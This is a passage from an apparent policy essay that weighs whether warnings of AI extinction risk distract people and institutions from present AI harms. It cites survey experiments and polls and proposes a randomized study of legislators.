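Critics of the campaigns often say that warnings of extinction distract from the harms AI already causes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient" way to avoid harms that people already know about. She points out that company heads issued their September warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop discussing tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. In Britain, a House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

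The charge combines two claims. The first is that individuals might worry less about bias or job losses after hearing about extinction. The second is that institutions such as newspapers, funders and parliaments might spend less time on those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about individuals. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with reading nothing. A negative number means the ratings fell, which would support the critics.

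| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Whether AI can cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI can cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large their impact would be | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
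| How large their impact would be | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The researchers adjusted the values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance.

Six of the seven changes are positive, though only one of those is clearly more than chance. The one negative change falls just short of statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the question with more people. The paper's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract", which is a little stronger than these results support. But the results make it unlikely that reading about extinction causes a large, general drop in concern about present harms.

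Public opinion since the September warnings has followed the same pattern. In the Associated Press poll, about as many Americans wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Voters still opposed data centres in November, two months after Lennard warned that people who talked of extinction were asking the public to ignore the centres.

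The claim about institutions is much harder to test. Survey participants can call both dangers serious, but an editor with one front page or a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. An institution could therefore neglect present harms even if readers and legislators remained just as worried about them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. The paper argues that attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases has grown alongside discussion of existential risk. That counts against the strongest version of the argument, but growth doesn't rule out distraction. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles on AI bias one year, then 130 on bias and 150 on extinction the next. Without the extinction stories, it might have run 200 on bias, or still only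 100 because people would have been less interested in AI.

The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reaches a similar judgement. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

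ControlAI could help test whether warnings about extinction distract legislators from other harms from AI. It can't brief every member of a parliament at once, so it could choose at random which members to approach first. Researchers could then compare how often briefed and unbriefed members asked about discrimination, deepfakes or jobs over the following months. If the briefed members asked less often, critics would have their first direct evidence of distraction. If they asked more often, learning about the risk of extinction might be one way that politicians become interested in AI more generally.
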